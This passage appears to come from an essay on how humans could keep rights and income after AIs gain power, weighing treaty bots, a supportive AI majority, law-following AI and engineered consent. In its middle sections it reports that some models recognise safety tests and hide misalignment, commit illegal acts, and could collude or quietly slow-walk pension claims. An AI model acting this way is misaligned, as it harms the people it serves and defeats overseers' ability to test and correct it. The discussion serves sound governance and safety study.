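Humans might do better to build enforcement bots early, before AIs become a rival party. Bostrom and Shulman think a group could more easily trust a bot for its own internal use, because it might know and trust everyone who built it. But a bot that people understood in 2026 might have to restrain the AIs of 2046. Its owners would need to upgrade it repeatedly, and each upgrade would give someone another chance to hide a flaw.

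### A majority that wants humans protected

Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a supermajority of digital minds that support protections for humans, rather than restraining how AIs vote. Developers would give these minds good lives and a desire to keep humans protected. An AI legislature could still lawfully abolish humans' pensions, but hardly any of its members would want to. Law-following AIs would not help in this case because they would obey a lawful repeal.

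The disposition to uphold human rights has to pass to successors because AIs may replace one another quickly. Suppose every AI supports human rights at first, but in each new generation 1 per cent of supporters' successors do not. After 41 generations, supporters would make up less than two-thirds of all AIs. After 138, they would make up less than a quarter and could no longer block a constitutional amendment that needed three-quarters of the vote. If a new generation arrived every year, the owner would be safe for the rest of her life. If one arrived every month, supporters would lose their two-thirds majority in about three and a half years. Reducing the loss to 0.1 per cent per generation would make that majority last about ten times as long.

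The real rate might not stay constant. Each generation of AIs could check the next for drift and correct it, with more control over the result than human teachers have. But AIs that spent nothing on humans might grow faster and outnumber those that supported humans. The strength of this pressure would depend on how much it cost to support humans.

### The 0.01 per cent bargain

Shulman and Bostrom think providing for humans could take a very small share of resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. The digital minds in this comparison are "super-beneficiaries", which could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

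Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think an ordinary person might find it more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy could become so large that people would have little use for the share they gave up. If neither side knows who will end up in control, both have a reason to prefer the split to a gamble on getting everything or nothing.

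Whether 0.01 per cent is generous depends on how large the economy becomes.

| Size of the economy compared with today | Human share compared with today's whole economy |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 100% |
| 1 million times | 10,000% |

If people together received 0.01 per cent of an economy 100 times as large as today's, each would have roughly 40 cents a day. They should not accept that split until the economy has grown at least 10,000-fold, and by then they might have nothing left to bargain with. A guaranteed income for each person, plus the 0.01 per cent share, would be safer during the transition.

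Bostrom and Shulman's later paper offers other minimums. They think the strongest case is for giving everyone at least a "fantastically good life". They see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all the resources civilisation could ever reach, or about 0.0008 per cent in total for everyone now alive, and the weakest case for letting present-day humanity control something like 10 per cent. Any of these could still leave the retired owner with nothing if a few rich people received the human share, so an agreement would have to specify how people divided it.

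The small share makes the bargain easier to keep. AIs that paid humans 0.01 per cent of their wealth every year would, after 1,000 years, be only about 10 per cent poorer than AIs that had paid nothing. They would also gain very little by robbing humans. But India's legislators objected in principle to paying the princes, and ended the payments even though they cost almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it is easier to describe a future in which humans and AIs both do well than to stop one group from later trampling on the other.

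### Are rules easier to instil than values?

All of these plans face the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers or users intend. Developers would have to train a law-following AI to obey the law, a treaty bot to enforce the treaty, and a supportive majority to favor humans keeping their rights. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that today's training methods give no strong guarantee of success, even when developers try hard.

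They reasonably reply that it is easier to build an AI that follows the law than one that has good values. People mostly agree on where to find the law, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what the rules mean. An AI can also obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. Testers can check much more easily whether it ever takes a house without a court order than whether it cares about the person living there.

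Understanding the law is no longer the main obstacle to building AIs that uphold human rights. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an AI that understood the law and had goals other than upholding people's rights might use its knowledge to find legal ways around them. If a rule barred a legislature of such AIs from taking a homeowner's house, they could still impose a 20,000-dollar levy that forced her to give it up. An AI that cared about her would have a reason to object to both the seizure and the levy.

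A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That may be true of an AI that weighs everyone's preferences, but a commercial AI follows its customer's instructions, and the customer may be a company that wants someone else's land. Legal limits are useful when someone with a capable AI wants to do something that others have voted to forbid.

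Developers could probably instil a few clear prohibitions more reliably than a full set of good values. But the easiest rules to instil, such as a ban on demolishing occupied homes, protect the owner only against the crudest attacks. Protecting her income against taxes and inflation takes judgement, which is harder to instil.

### Do current AIs keep to rules?

The evidence suggests that developers cannot yet rely on AIs to follow even simple rules. AI companies already instruct their models to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Yet *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* reports that current systems have done things that would be illegal if a person did them, such as insider trading. It also names unlawful hacking as one of the most prominent risks from AIs that can use computers.

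An AI needs to get the facts right as well as the law, and the paper suggests testing whether AIs can identify legally relevant facts. An AI bailiff that mistook a real eviction for a training exercise could force the owner out of their home while registering no breach of the rules.

Tests may also miss failures. According to the same paper, some models recognise safety tests, and some have concealed their misalignment. An AI could therefore pass every test and still do its job badly once nobody was checking.

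This matters for the owner because officials can deprive people of a right by administering it badly. An AI pension office that thought payments to retired humans were unfair could lose forms and process claims slowly without refusing any. An AI's ethical doubts could also help the owner if they led it to delay an unjust eviction. But people cannot count on protection they don't know about, and a government that discovered it might retrain the AI.

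O'Keefe and colleagues observed in 2025 that alignment techniques often failed in the leading models and had theoretical limits when used on systems smarter than people. Developers therefore can't assume that a newer model will follow a rule because the previous one did. This is particularly worrying for Shulman and Bostrom's plan, which requires a disposition to survive many generations.

Groups of AIs could have problems of their own. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that AIs might collude to fix prices, or compete so destructively that they bring down entire markets. They could also neglect people. Even if every AI at a pension agency supported a pensioner's rights, they could all fail to notice that her payments had stopped if each assumed that another was checking.

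A government could reduce that risk by making one AI responsible for each pension or eviction decision and publishing what that AI had to check. The paper also proposes that developers test before release whether their AIs obey the law, monitor them afterwards and report failures, and that independent experts examine the results.

Developers did not design today's AI systems mainly to obey the law. A system designed for that purpose might do better, but developers would build it with much the same methods.

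### Would it wrong the AIs?

Suppose developers did learn to make AIs that sincerely wanted humans to keep their property. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to design someone to consent. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect their elders and the law. Many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child obedient, because the child's own mind would play no part in the process.

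They offer two replies to the comparison with engineering a child's desires. First, parents can leave a child's inclinations alone, but a programmer has to give an AI some preferences and may as well choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might suffer because the added desire conflicts with deeper ones, and developers might be able to build an AI without such a conflict.

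These replies work much better for an AI built from scratch than for Emma, the emulation made from human brain scans. She would already have her own inclinations, and a company that added loyalty to humans would override them. She might still feel that something was wrong but be unable to act on it.

What the AIs consent to also matters. An AI that wants to leave an old woman's house alone gives up almost nothing by doing so, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that engineered consent could be used to justify far worse treatment. An unusually compliant AI might agree to miserable work and then copy itself into an enormous exploited class. Bostrom and Shulman would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Within that limit, designing AIs to respect a few human rights seems acceptable, and less harmful to them than building AIs that resented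 those rights and then forcing them to comply.

### Making protection permanent

A treaty bot would enforce a bad agreement as faithfully as a good one. Bostrom and Shulman note that such AIs could uphold either minority rights or tyranny. In March 1861, the US Congress tried to prevent a civil war by proposing a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, and if incorruptible machines had enforced it, the amendment that ended slavery four years later would have been impossible.

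Law-following AIs would raise a milder version of this problem. The original US Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and some northern officials and juries refused to help. A marshal who strictly followed the law would have sent those people back. O'Keefe and his co-authors think legal systems probably need some disobedience to improve, and they leave open how strictly an AI should obey the law. The more discretion an AI has, the more its owner depends on its values.

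People could make similar mistakes today. A treaty that protected all existing property forever would preserve today's very unequal distribution of wealth, and might deny resources to AIs that later turned out to be capable of suffering. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that remove the will to reverse them. But the supportive AI majority they propose could remove that will. If AIs were designed to favour an arrangement and to build successors that favoured it, they might never ask whether it was still fair.

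A treaty with an expiry date would let both sides reconsider, but it would favour whichever side was stronger when the date arrived, as white Zimbabweans found with their reserved seats in parliament. A treaty that lasted until humans and AIs both agreed to change it would be safer for the owner, though it would let humans block changes that AIs deserved. That drawback seems acceptable if the treaty covers only a few things, such as her home, her physical safety and an income she can live on, and leaves the rest of the law open to change.
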